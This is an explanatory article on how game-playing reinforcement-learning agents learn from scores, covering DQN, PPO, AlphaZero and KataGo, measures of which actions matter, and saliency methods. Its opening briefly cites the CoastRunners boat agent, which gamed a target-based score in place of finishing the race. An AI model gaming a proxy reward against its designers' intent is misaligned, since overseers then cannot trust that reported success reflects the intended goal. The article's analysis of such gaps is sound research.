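# How game-playing agents trained on score differ from human players, and what their actions mean

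## How an agent learns a game from its score

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number in return, and training makes the actions that led to higher numbers more likely. In a game, the number usually comes from the score. Programs trained this way, called agents, now play chess and Go better than any human and outscore people at many video games, but they start without the knowledge that people bring to a game. A person told to play a boat race tries to finish it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners doesn't reward progress around the course, only hitting targets along the route. An agent trained on that score has no other information about the goal, so it treats the finish line as a group of pixels that may or may not appear before the score changes.

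*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, traces many of its cases to this gap between a designer's implicit goals and the agent's explicit objective. The size of the gap in a given game depends on what the agent receives and how training uses it.

### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning divides a game into time steps. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation (the state), picks one of the available moves (the action) and gets a number (the reward). The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each action in each state.

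*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes an agent that learned to play seven games on the Atari 2600, an early home console. The agent's state was the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, because a single screen can't show which way a ball is moving. Its actions were the 4 to 18 joystick moves and button presses the game allowed, and its reward was the change in the game's score. The agent got neither the rules nor a list of objects, and it surpassed an expert human player on three of the games.

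A reward may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it, so agents don't maximise the next reward. They maximise the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones shrunk:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t} r_{t'}$$

Here $T$ is the step at which the game ends and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a prize of 100 points counts as about 37 points now if it is 100 steps away, and as less than one point if it is 500 steps away. An agent that takes a small bonus nearby and ignores a large one across the map may therefore be correctly maximizing its discounted score.

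The action value $Q$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$. Averaging $Q$ over the policy's own action probabilities gives the state value $V$, and the difference between the two is the advantage:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a\right]$$

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

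The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Suppose a paddle in a tennis-like game can go up, go down or stay, with action values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and the policy picks them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Then the average, $V$, is 0.5, so going up has an advantage of +0.3 and the other two actions have −0.3 each. If the ball is at the far end of the court and all three actions are worth 0.5, every advantage is zero.

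All of these quantities are defined for a particular policy. $Q$ is the expected result if the agent continues to follow its own policy, so a brilliant sacrifice has a low action value for an agent that can't follow it up.

### Two ways of changing the network

Value-based training teaches a network to estimate action values and then plays whichever action has the highest estimate. The network of Mnih and colleagues, a deep Q-network or DQN, has one output per action. After each step the program stores what happened (the state, the action, the reward, the next state) in a memory of the million most recent frames. It then draws 32 stored steps at random and compares the network's estimate for each with a target:

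$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The target is the reward the agent received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$, as estimated by the network itself. A small change to the weights then brings the estimate closer to the target. Nobody labels the right action. The screen just before the agent scores gains a high value first, then the screen before that one, so the value of scoring spreads backwards through the game. Because the target uses the maximum, DQN is trained to estimate $Q^*$, the action value under the best possible later play, rather than under the agent's current policy. To make the agent explore, the program replaces all of its choices with random actions at first, then gradually fewer, down to one in ten after a million frames.

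Policy-gradient training adjusts the action probabilities directly. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the usual version, proximal policy optimization, or PPO. The agent plays for a stretch, and the program then estimates an advantage for each action, which is the rewards that followed it, plus the estimated value of the state where the stretch ended, minus the value predicted for the state where the agent took the action. The update raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. These estimates are noisy. An irrelevant action just before a lucky point gets some of the credit, and only averaging over a lot of play removes that credit.

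Large updates can wreck a policy, so PPO optimises a clipped objective:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action with probability 0.30. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops paying for increases beyond 0.36, and if negative, it stops paying for decreases below 0.24. The clip removes the incentive for a bigger change without forbidding one, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. On seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with none.

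PPO's objective often also includes an entropy bonus, a small multiple of the policy's entropy that keeps the agent exploring. Entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$, measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across actions. It is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) describes a policy trained with this bonus as succeeding "while acting as randomly as possible".

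When the ball is at the far end of the court and every advantage is near zero, the score doesn't consistently favour any action, and the entropy bonus pushes the policy towards choosing all actions equally often. The paddle then jitters for no reason related to the game. A DQN agent in the same situation takes the action with the highest estimate, even if the margin is tiny, so it may drift steadily in one direction and look purposeful even though it has just as little reason to move that way.

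When Mnih and colleagues trained their agent on game scores, they counted every positive reward as +1 and every negative one as −1, so that one learning rate would suit all seven games. They acknowledged that the agent then cannot tell a large reward from a small one. It therefore learned to maximise a discounted count of scoring events, which is close to the on-screen score in some games and rather far from it in others.

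### Self-play and tree search

Chess and Go give training no usable score until the game ends, and the agent needs an opponent. In self-play, the agent plays copies of itself. LCZero's *Lc0 training* (2018), an article from the volunteer project behind the chess program Leela Chess Zero, describes the cycle. The network starts with random weights and no chess knowledge beyond the legal moves, so its first games are nearly random, but they still end in wins, losses and draws. The project collects a batch of games (32,000 in one of its runs), trains the network to better predict their results and good moves, and plays the next batch with the updated network. The opponent therefore improves at the same rate as the agent. It also means the agent trains only on the kinds of position that it and its copies play into.

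The best-known design of this type is AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied it to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero uses one network, which takes in the board and has two outputs. The policy head gives each move a probability, and the value head estimates the result of the game as a number from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), with 0 for a draw.

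Neither head chooses the move alone. Before each move the program runs a tree search, exploring possible continuations one at a time. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the selection rule for KataGo, an open-source Go program of the same type. From each position the search follows the move $c$ with the highest

$$\text{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + 1.1\, P(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1 + N(c)}$$

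Here $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, and $N_{\text{all}}$ is the sum of those counts over every move available in the position. $P(c)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, and $V(c)$ is the mean value of the positions the search has reached after it. Suppose the search has made 100 visits. The move with the highest probability, 0.60, has 70 visits and an average value of 0.50, so the formula gives 0.59. Another move has a probability of only 0.05, with three visits and an average value of 0.55, so the formula gives 0.69. The search tries this second move next, and will keep returning to it if its average value stays high. In match play, AlphaZero picks the most visited move.

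Training then feeds the outcome of the search back into the network. AlphaZero minimises

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value head's estimate $v$ towards the game's actual result $z$. The second pulls the policy head's probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of visits each move received, and the third keeps the weights $\theta$ small. The policy head therefore learns to predict the result of an 800-simulation search without running it, and better predictions improve the next search. After 44 million games of chess against itself, AlphaZero lost none of 100 games to Stockfish, then a champion chess program. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

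AlphaZero's objective doesn't discount later rewards, so a win in 30 moves and a win in 130 are both worth +1, and it has no particular incentive to finish a won game quickly. A puzzling move may come from the policy head's first guess or from the search. A simple way to tell which is to turn off the search and look at the network's raw preference.

### Which systems learned without human games

AlphaZero, KataGo, the self-play version of Leela Chess Zero, and the DQN and PPO agents that play Atari games all learned from scores or results, with no human games to copy. The version of AlphaGo that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016 instead began by learning to predict human experts' moves, then improved through self-play. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, also began with recordings of human matches.

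In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line that broke with what Go players learn from childhood. The move is good evidence that a program can leave human habits behind, but weak evidence about what a program learns when it starts without them. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor that started from random play, provides better evidence about that. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, its lead researcher David Silver recalls that it rediscovered the corner sequences humans play and later dropped some of them for its own.

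Even self-taught programs differ in how much they are given besides the score. AlphaZero had the exact rules of the game, which its search used to simulate moves, and an input format shaped like the board. Wu gave KataGo more, adding input features specific to Go and training the network to predict who would own each point of the board at the end of the game and the final margin, because a win or loss alone gives little information about which part of the board went wrong.

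KataGo's 2019 networks were trained without human positions, but its later networks had some contact with human play. According to KataGo's account of its 2020 run, the first 117 days used no outside data and the last 40 used some experimentally. According to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, human games and other outside sources supplied starting positions, or hints at moves worth a deeper search, for 5 to 10% of the data. Self-play still produced every game the network learned from. KataGo's current public run continues this practice. It has passed 106 million training games and moved to a newer type of network, the transformer, in August 2026.

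Leela's official runs use reinforcement learning, but volunteers then train further networks, often stronger ones, to imitate the stored self-play data, according to LCZero. Neither kind is trained on human games, but the Maia networks, which run in the same software, are. LCZero's *Human Sparring Networks* offers them as humanlike practice opponents. Similarly, KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a network from July 2024 as trained to predict human moves at every rank. A finding about "a Leela network" or "a KataGo network" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of network it concerns.

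### What it means to ask what an action means

Suppose an agent in a boat game turns left just before a buoy. Someone who asks what the turn means may want to know what it achieves, which is a question about action values. The agent might go on to collect an average of twelve points if it turns and seven if it doesn't. Researchers can answer this question by replaying the game both ways from the same moment, without looking inside the network.

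Or the person may want to know what in the input caused the turn. The buoy is the obvious candidate, but the network may be responding only to the shoreline if the same stretch of it always appears beside the buoy.

The question may instead be about the goal the turn serves. Hitting targets, hugging the shore and finishing the course may all have earned the same points during training, in which case the score didn't favor one goal over the others. An agent might also have no goal in any useful sense, only many reactions that together produce good play.

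Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. The turn can be worth five points even if it depends on the wrong cue, and we can know what caused it without knowing whether it achieved anything.

The evidence comes at three levels. Watching the agent play is the easiest, and it shows what the agent does and how well that works. But the buoy and the shoreline always appear together in ordinary play, so watching is a poor way of telling which one causes the agent's actions.

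Reading activations means examining the numbers inside the network while it processes a state. Researchers often do this with a probe, a small model trained to recover a fact, such as the buoy's position, from those numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

Intervening means changing something on purpose and checking whether behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. An experimenter can erase the buoy and leave the shoreline, or overwrite the activations that seem to encode the buoy. If the buoy causes the turn, the turn should disappear. This is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, but it can mislead. The edited screen may look unlike anything the agent saw in training, and the agent may miss the turn only because the picture is strange. A careful experimenter therefore also erases something of the same size that should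 be irrelevant, and checks that the boat still turns.

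## Which actions matter and which are arbitrary

Many of an agent's actions make no difference to its score. Training on the score can't favour one of these actions over another, so which one the agent takes depends on accidents of training.

### A paddle with time to spare

Suppose a ball will land in 40 steps, 10 cells to the right of a paddle. At each step the paddle can move one cell left, stay, or move one cell right. Returning the ball gives a reward of 1, missing it ends the game, and the discount factor is 0.99. For simplicity, we count only the reward for this ball and assume the agent plays well after the step in question.

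The slack is the number of steps left minus the number of cells away, which is 30 here. Moving right leaves the slack unchanged, because both numbers fall by one. Staying reduces it by 1 and moving left reduces it by 2. While the slack is at least 2, the agent can take any of the three actions and still reach the ball, so all three have the same value, which is $0.99^{40}$ here, or about 0.67. Discounting doesn't make their values differ, because the ball lands at the same time whatever the paddle does. The paddle could move 15 cells left, turn round and arrive exactly on time for the same reward.

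Now suppose the ball is 10 steps away and the paddle is still 10 cells from it, so the slack is 0. Moving right is worth $0.99^{10}$, about 0.90, and the other two actions are worth nothing.

A softmax policy turns action values into probabilities:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the probabilities favour higher values. At a temperature of 0.1, the paddle with 30 steps of slack picks each action a third of the time. With no slack, it moves right with probability 0.9998. The same rule produces both the early random movement and the later direct movement toward the ball, which a spectator may read as hesitation followed by resolve.

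| Slack | Steps left | Value of left, stay, right | Softmax probabilities | Value gap | Value range | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 11 | 0, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.0001, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 10 | 0, 0, 0.90 | 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.9998 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.002 |

Discounting favours the direct route when a detour delays the reward, but only weakly. Two wasted steps on the way to a one-point reward 40 steps away lower its discounted value from 0.669 to 0.656. If a network's value estimates are off by 0.02, the agent may well take the detour.

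### Measures of importance and where they mislead

The value gap is the best action's value minus the next best action's. The value range is the highest action value minus the lowest. The HIGHLIGHTS method uses this range to pick scenes for video summaries of an agent's play. Policy entropy measures only how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions, so it can be computed without action values.

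The row for slack 1 shows the weakness of the value gap. Staying and moving right are equally good, so the gap is zero, yet moving left loses the game. A zero gap means only that at least two actions are tied for best, and the others may be much worse.

The value range flags states where a move can lose the game, but it flags too many other states as well. In most chess positions some legal move gives away the queen, so the range is large on nearly every turn. It also shrinks with distance from the reward. A paddle with no slack and 30 steps to go has a range of 0.74 instead of 0.90, although a mistake is just as fatal. *Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) found both problems in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure, and only the treasure gives a reward. The value gap marked every state along the best route about equally, and the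 value range mostly marked states near the treasure, so neither measure singled out the key and the door.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, used a compromise. They called a state critical if the best action's value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

This is the expected loss from acting at random for one step. For the paddle, it rises as slack falls, as it should, from 0 at slack 30 to 0.30 at slack 1 and 0.60 at slack 0.

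They also tried defining critical states by low entropy, and found it less reliable. Low entropy marks importance only if training rewards randomness everywhere else, as their method did. Plain score maximisation can produce a policy that is almost deterministic in every state. A paddle trained this way might always move left at slack 30, even though the move is arbitrary there, and its entropy would be as low as at slack 0. Even with a reward for randomness, the policy could exploit quirks of the environment such as action clipping. If a simulator treats every steering command beyond a limit as the limit itself, the policy can spread its probability over many commands with the same effect, so its entropy is high although its behaviour is fixed.

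Some recent work instead treats high entropy as a sign that a choice matters. *CARL* (2025) reports clearly higher entropy in critical states for language-model agents, whose policies were first trained on human text. *DiVeR* (2026) similarly takes disagreement among a robot policy's candidate actions as a sign that the choice matters. The two readings are compatible. A paddle agent that has mastered its game puts nearly all its probability on one action when only that action works, while a policy that hasn't settled a hard choice spreads its probability over several. Entropy measures that spread, so inferring importance from it requires knowing how the policy was trained.

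When an agent's action probabilities are nearly equal, even identifying its preferred action is risky. In *SPOTting the Future*, Gozlan and Goldman (2026) repeatedly sample actions from a policy and simulate what follows each one. They prove that as a policy over $k$ actions approaches uniform, the chance that the most frequently sampled action is not the most probable one approaches $(k-1)/k$. For the paddle, which has three actions, that limit is two-thirds.

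An action's stability across similar states is also a poor guide to its importance. In *STACHE*, Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) counted the connected, similar states in which an agent's action stayed the same in a taxi game. The trained agent's choice to pick up a passenger held in 3 states, while a routine move south held in 125. An untrained network's choice to drive into a wall held in 9 states, three times as many as the trained agent's correct pickup.

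### How estimation errors decide close choices

The value gap and value range both depend on a network's estimates, which can be wrong. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a small error can change what an agent does. The agent repeatedly chooses between eating cake and abstaining. Eating cake gives an immediate reward of 1, but half the time it sends the agent to a bad state permanently. Abstaining is better by only a tiny amount, $\epsilon$. If the estimates are off by $\epsilon$, the agent may eat cake every time, which is the worst policy available.

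Eating cake at every opportunity loses more than the gap between the optimal action values, because the optimal action value of cake assumes that the agent eats it once and never again. The loss is $\epsilon/(1-\gamma/2)$, which is almost twice the gap when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

Atari games have the same structure. A frame lasts a sixtieth of a second and agents typically choose an action every fourth frame, so a single wrong action does little damage if the agent corrects it straight away. Several in a row can do much more. From slack 30, each of 15 consecutive moves to the left has a value gap of zero, but after the last one the paddle has no slack. Adding up the importance of single actions can therefore badly underestimate the importance of a stretch of play.

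One remedy that Bellemare and colleagues tested, advantage learning, widens the gaps during training. It lowers each action's training target in proportion to how far the action falls short of the best one:

$$y_{\text{AL}} = y - \alpha\left[\max_b Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

With exact values and a single best action, advantage learning multiplies the gap in value between the best action and each other action by $1/(1-\alpha)$, or ten at $\alpha = 0.9$, and leaves the best action on top. In a test on 60 Atari games, DQN with only this change to its learning rule scored significantly better than the original on 37 games and significantly worse on one. The median improvement was 8.4% and the average was 27.0%, so a few games improved a great deal.

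The result is good evidence that small gaps cause real mistakes. It also makes gaps an awkward measure of importance, because two agents can agree on every best action and still have gaps that differ tenfold. Ties are a bigger problem because the mathematical guarantee for this family of learning rules covers only one of the tied actions. Training may therefore undervalue an equally good alternative and create a gap where the game has none.

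### Replacing actions and measuring the loss

A more direct test changes the play instead of trusting the estimates. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, defined the true criticality of a moment as the reward an agent loses, on average, if random actions replace its next $n$ choices:

$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R]$$

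Here $\pi'$ is the same policy with those $n$ actions randomised. The experimenter saves the game at time $t$, lets the agent play on, then reloads and replays many times with random substitutes. When $n = 1$ and the values are correct, the result equals Huang and colleagues' measure. Larger $n$ adds information. For example, when a paddle has slack 30, any 15 actions can be replaced without loss.

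Replaying every moment is slow, so Grushin and colleagues used a faster measure, based on the difference between the best and worst actions, and calibrated it against the true losses. They converted it into a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can very probably take without losing more than a chosen amount. In the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of the agent's losses came in the 5% of moments with the smallest margins. That is far better than chance, but more than half of the losses still came at moments with larger margins.

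In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) ranked all of a policy's decisions by how much the agent's success depended on them. They ran the agent many times, each time replacing its choices in a random selection of states with a default, usually "repeat the previous action", and marked each run as a pass or a fail according to its score. They then scored each state using formulas from software debugging that locate a faulty line of code by comparing failed and successful tests. To check the ranking, they kept the policy's choices only in the top-ranked states, used the default everywhere else, and measured the reward.

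The table gives the smallest share of the original policy that recovered 90% of its score, under their ranking and under a random one.

| Game | States kept, ranked | States kept, random | Steps decided by the policy, ranked | Steps decided by the policy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Krull | 75% | 99% | 35% | 98% |
| Seaquest | 48% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
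| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The share of states where a policy can be replaced may overstate the share of moves that can be. Important states may come up often, so a policy kept in only 30% of states can still decide 93% of the moves. Of the 23 Atari games tested, 17 reached the 90% mark, but in 13 of those the original policy still made at least 84% of the moves. The evidence that most moves are replaceable is strong for Pong but weak for Space Invaders.

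These figures probably overstate how many moves matter, because the ranking is crude. Pouget and colleagues kept the number of states manageable by shrinking each screen to 18 by 14 grey pixels, which can merge situations that call for different actions. When they instead gave the method the coordinates of the ball and paddle in Breakout, the share of steps fell from 54% to 41%.

The choice of default action can also affect which states rank as important. If the default is to repeat the last action, a paddle at slack 0 that is already moving right loses nothing by following it, so that state ranks as unimportant even though either other action would lose. When Pouget and colleagues reran their experiments with random actions as the default, the results were similar or slightly worse, differing by at most 10% in most games.

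In the same study, a good and a bad policy for CartPole, a pole-balancing task, agreed on 80% of actions in the most important tenth of states. The policies had apparently learned what to do in these states first, and most of the difference in skill came from states ranked as less important.

### Agents that pay for control

Jacq and colleagues trained an agent with one extra action, which hands the current step to a default policy. Every other action incurs a penalty, $\eta$. The best policy uses its own action only where that action's value exceeds the default's expected value by more than $\eta$. With a random default, this difference is again the best value minus the average, except that the values now include future penalties.

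In Breakout, the agent took control shortly before the ball reached the paddle and left its other actions to chance. In Bowling, it took control while aiming and gave it up after releasing the ball, when its actions no longer had any effect. In Gravitar, agents that chose fewer than 10% of their actions scored almost as much as an ordinary DQN. In Zaxxon, they reached 80% of DQN's score while choosing fewer than 30% of their actions. In Frostbite, a small penalty doubled the score, which the researchers attribute to better exploration. Each figure is an average of only three training runs.

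These agents trained with the penalty from the start, so the results show where in a game control is worth the penalty, not which actions of an existing agent matter. *StateMask* looks for those actions by training a separate network to choose the steps where an existing agent can act at random without hurting its result. *RICE* (2024) simplified the training by giving this network a bonus reward for every step it randomises. A step's importance is then the probability that the network does not randomise it.

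Replacing actions at random measures the average loss, which can hide a rare disaster. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) instead looks for the worst case in policies that imitate demonstrations. It trains an adversary to disturb actions within a fixed limit, and calls a state critical if some small disturbance sharply lowers the chance of success. With the paddle at slack 1, a random action loses the ball one time in three, but an adversary free to pick any action can make the agent lose it every time.

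### Slack moves in won Go games

A Go program trained only on wins and losses gets +1 whether it wins by half a point or by 50. Suppose it is far ahead and has one move that wins 98% of the time, by about 2 points, and another that wins 97% of the time, by about 15. It plays the first. To a human opponent, the program seems to be giving points away, but the move isn't arbitrary, because it raises the program's chance of winning by one percentage point.

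Later in the same game, every sensible move may win more than 99.9% of the time, and then the choice is close to arbitrary. If all the values are equal, the PUCT rule ends up distributing the search's visits in proportion to the policy head's probabilities, so the most visited move is the one the policy head already gave the highest probability. Training on those visits only confirms that preference, so an accidental preference from early in training can persist, and the program may play a pointless move with high confidence.

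KataGo's network predicts the final margin as well as the winner, but a prediction alone doesn't change which move is best. Wu also changed what the search maximises, by adding a score term to the usual value of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

$$u(x) = \text{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the final margin, $x_0$ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search, $b$ is the width of the board and $c$ is the weight on the score.

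Suppose the score term has a weight of 0.5 on a 19-by-19 board, the expected lead is 10 points, and KataGo can choose between a move that certainly wins by 10 and one that certainly wins by 5. The two moves would have equal value without the score term, which makes the first worth about 0.08 more. That is equivalent to about 4 percentage points of winning probability, since turning a win into a loss lowers the value by 2. KataGo therefore has a reason to keep the five points and will accept some risk to do so. The arctangent keeps the score term between −0.5 and +0.5, so no margin can make a certain loss better than a certain win. Because $x_0$ follows the expected result, the curve stays steepest around the current margin, so points still affect the choice of move in a game that is already won.

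### Idle actions that may be preparation

An action that looks idle may prepare for a later one. A Ms. Pac-Man agent might wait beside a power pill until the ghosts come close, because if it eats the pill then, it can eat them too. In Atari Pong, the ball's angle depends on which part of the paddle it hits, so some of the back-and-forth movement treated as worthless in the paddle example could be positioning the paddle to aim the ball.

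Replaying the game with a different action can show whether an agent's wait was preparation or arbitrary. The experimenter saves the game just before the wait and runs it many times from there. The agent waits in half of the runs and does something else in the other half, and the same policy makes all the later choices. If the wait was preparation, the average score is lower without it, even if the two sets of games look alike for a while.

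The replay has to run long enough for the preparation to affect the score. Grushin and colleagues calculated that if rewards arrive at a steady average rate, stopping after $h$ steps misses an expected fraction $\gamma^h$ of the effect, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the replay needs 459 steps to bring the missing fraction below 1%. In Go, the replay must run to the end of the game, because the result comes only then and AlphaZero-type programs don't discount it.

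Replacing one action may not be enough, since the agent can go back to the pill and resume waiting on the next step. Replacing a longer stretch prevents that, but it may put the agent in a situation it never met in training, where it could fail even if the replaced actions didn't matter. A useful control is to randomise the same number of actions elsewhere. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this in six environments. Random actions at the states its method had picked out caused more failures than the same number of random actions at randomly chosen states.

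Small effects also take many replays to detect. If an agent wins about half its games, reliably detecting a one-percentage-point difference in win rate between two actions takes roughly 40,000 replays with each action, so finding no difference after 100 replays is weak evidence that an action is arbitrary.

The answer also applies only to the policy that plays the rest of the game, so AlphaGo's Move 37 could look pointless if a much weaker program took over after it.

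## What people notice on the screen and what agents respond to

Replaying a game with one action changed shows how much the action matters, but not what on the screen prompted it. Spectators tend to assume the agent responded to whatever they would have noticed themselves. This assumption is risky because people come to a new game already knowing that ladders lead up and spikes hurt, while an agent trained on the score starts with only pixels.

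### What people bring to a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on such knowledge by changing a game so that the knowledge no longer helped. They built a browser game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids spikes and an angry pink creature to fetch a key and then reach a door. Most of the altered versions changed only how the game looked. Each version had 120 players, recruited online, who could play only once, for at most 30 minutes. The players knew that the arrow keys were the controls but weren't told the goal.

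| What the version hid or changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| How to climb a ladder | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| What each object is | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Which surfaces support or lift the player | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| What each object is, with misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Surfaces, plus any likeness between them | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
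| What each object is, plus which things are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of the visual cues | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

The researchers drew the objects as plain coloured blocks to hide what they were. Nearly everyone went to the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 players did so when the objects were blocks. In another, misleading version, coins and ice cream marked the dangers and the ladders looked like fire.

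Two of the versions added a second disguise to an earlier version, so subtracting the earlier version's time gives the effect of the second disguise. Surrounding the plain blocks with decoys, so that nothing stood out as an object, added 3.4 minutes. Giving every platform and ladder its own texture, so that players couldn't apply what they learned about one to the next, added 2.9 minutes. Hiding what the objects were had a smaller effect, adding 2.5 minutes to the original time. People apparently depend even more on general expectations, such as that distinct things are worth visiting and similar things behave alike, than on knowing what a key is for.

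Physics mattered less in this game. Players took about 3 minutes when the researchers rotated the whole picture 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways, or reversed the arrow keys. The 20-minute figure for the hardest version probably understates the difficulty, since many players gave up even after the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a learning agent on a smaller game, in which a robot has to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 inputs. Another forty, who played with textures that hid what everything was, needed about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. The agent needed about 4 million inputs for either version. In further tests, hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent, but removing visual similarity nearly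 doubled the steps it needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the screen. This design gives the agent a useful assumption before any training, because what it learns about a ladder in one place carries over to any ladder that looks the same.

This agent learned from a curiosity bonus as well as the score. The game gives a reward only at the end, and an ordinary agent had come nowhere near finishing after 10 million steps, so the researchers added an extra reward for reaching situations the agent predicts poorly. They also averaged only over training runs that succeeded. The comparison is good evidence that the disguises made the game harder for people by removing meaning rather than by complicating the picture. It is weaker evidence of how quickly agents of this kind learn.

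### How a key comes to matter to an agent

Suppose an agent trained by DQN's rule plays the key-and-door game, with a reward of 1 at the door and none anywhere else. Until it first succeeds, it receives no reward, so its experience gives it no reason to value the key above a patch of wall. After the first success, value spreads backwards from the door to the key. If the door is 100 steps beyond the key and the discount factor is 0.99, picking up the key becomes worth about 0.37, and walking past it is worth less. That difference is all the key means to the agent. If the key always lies on the same ledge, the ledge's pixels predict the reward just as well.

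The same is true of a skull. Many games don't deduct points for dying. Death only stops or delays the collection of later points, so it doesn't affect the score of an agent that can't yet earn any.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in Ms. Pac-Man. Several partly trained agents failed to avoid the ghosts, and the researchers found that being caught earned a reward of zero. A person assumes that being caught is bad, but these agents could have learned it only from the points they missed afterwards, and they had not.

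Human expectations can also hurt performance. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a visible princess and rewards hidden in the empty space around her. All 30 players assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as the players did.

Unlike agents trained only on score, systems pretrained on human pictures and text can draw on knowledge about familiar objects. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) uses a pretrained vision-language model to choose which past experiences an agent should train on most. The researchers altered only the frames that this model received, drawing keys as lava and doors as boxes, or covering every object with an abstract pattern. The game and the agent's own input stayed the same, yet the agent learned more slowly and succeeded less often. The vision-language model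 had been supplying the kind of knowledge that Dubey's disguises kept people from using.

### Measuring what a network responds to

A saliency map is a heat map of how much each part of the input affects a network's output. The method of Greydanus and colleagues finds this out by blurring the picture a little at a time:

1. Run the network on the current frame and record its logits, the numbers that the softmax turns into action probabilities.
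2. Blur a small patch of the frame and leave the rest alone.
3. Run the network again and measure how far the logits have moved.
4. Repeat for patches all over the frame and colour each place by the size of the change.

For a frame $I_t$ and a patch centred on pixel $(i,j)$, the blurred frame is

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A(I_t) \odot M_{ij}$$

Here $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $M_{ij}$ is a mask that is close to 1 at the patch's centre and fades to 0 around it, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. If $u$ stands for the logits, the saliency of the patch is

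$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert u(I_t) - u(\Phi(I_t,i,j)) \right\rVert^2$$

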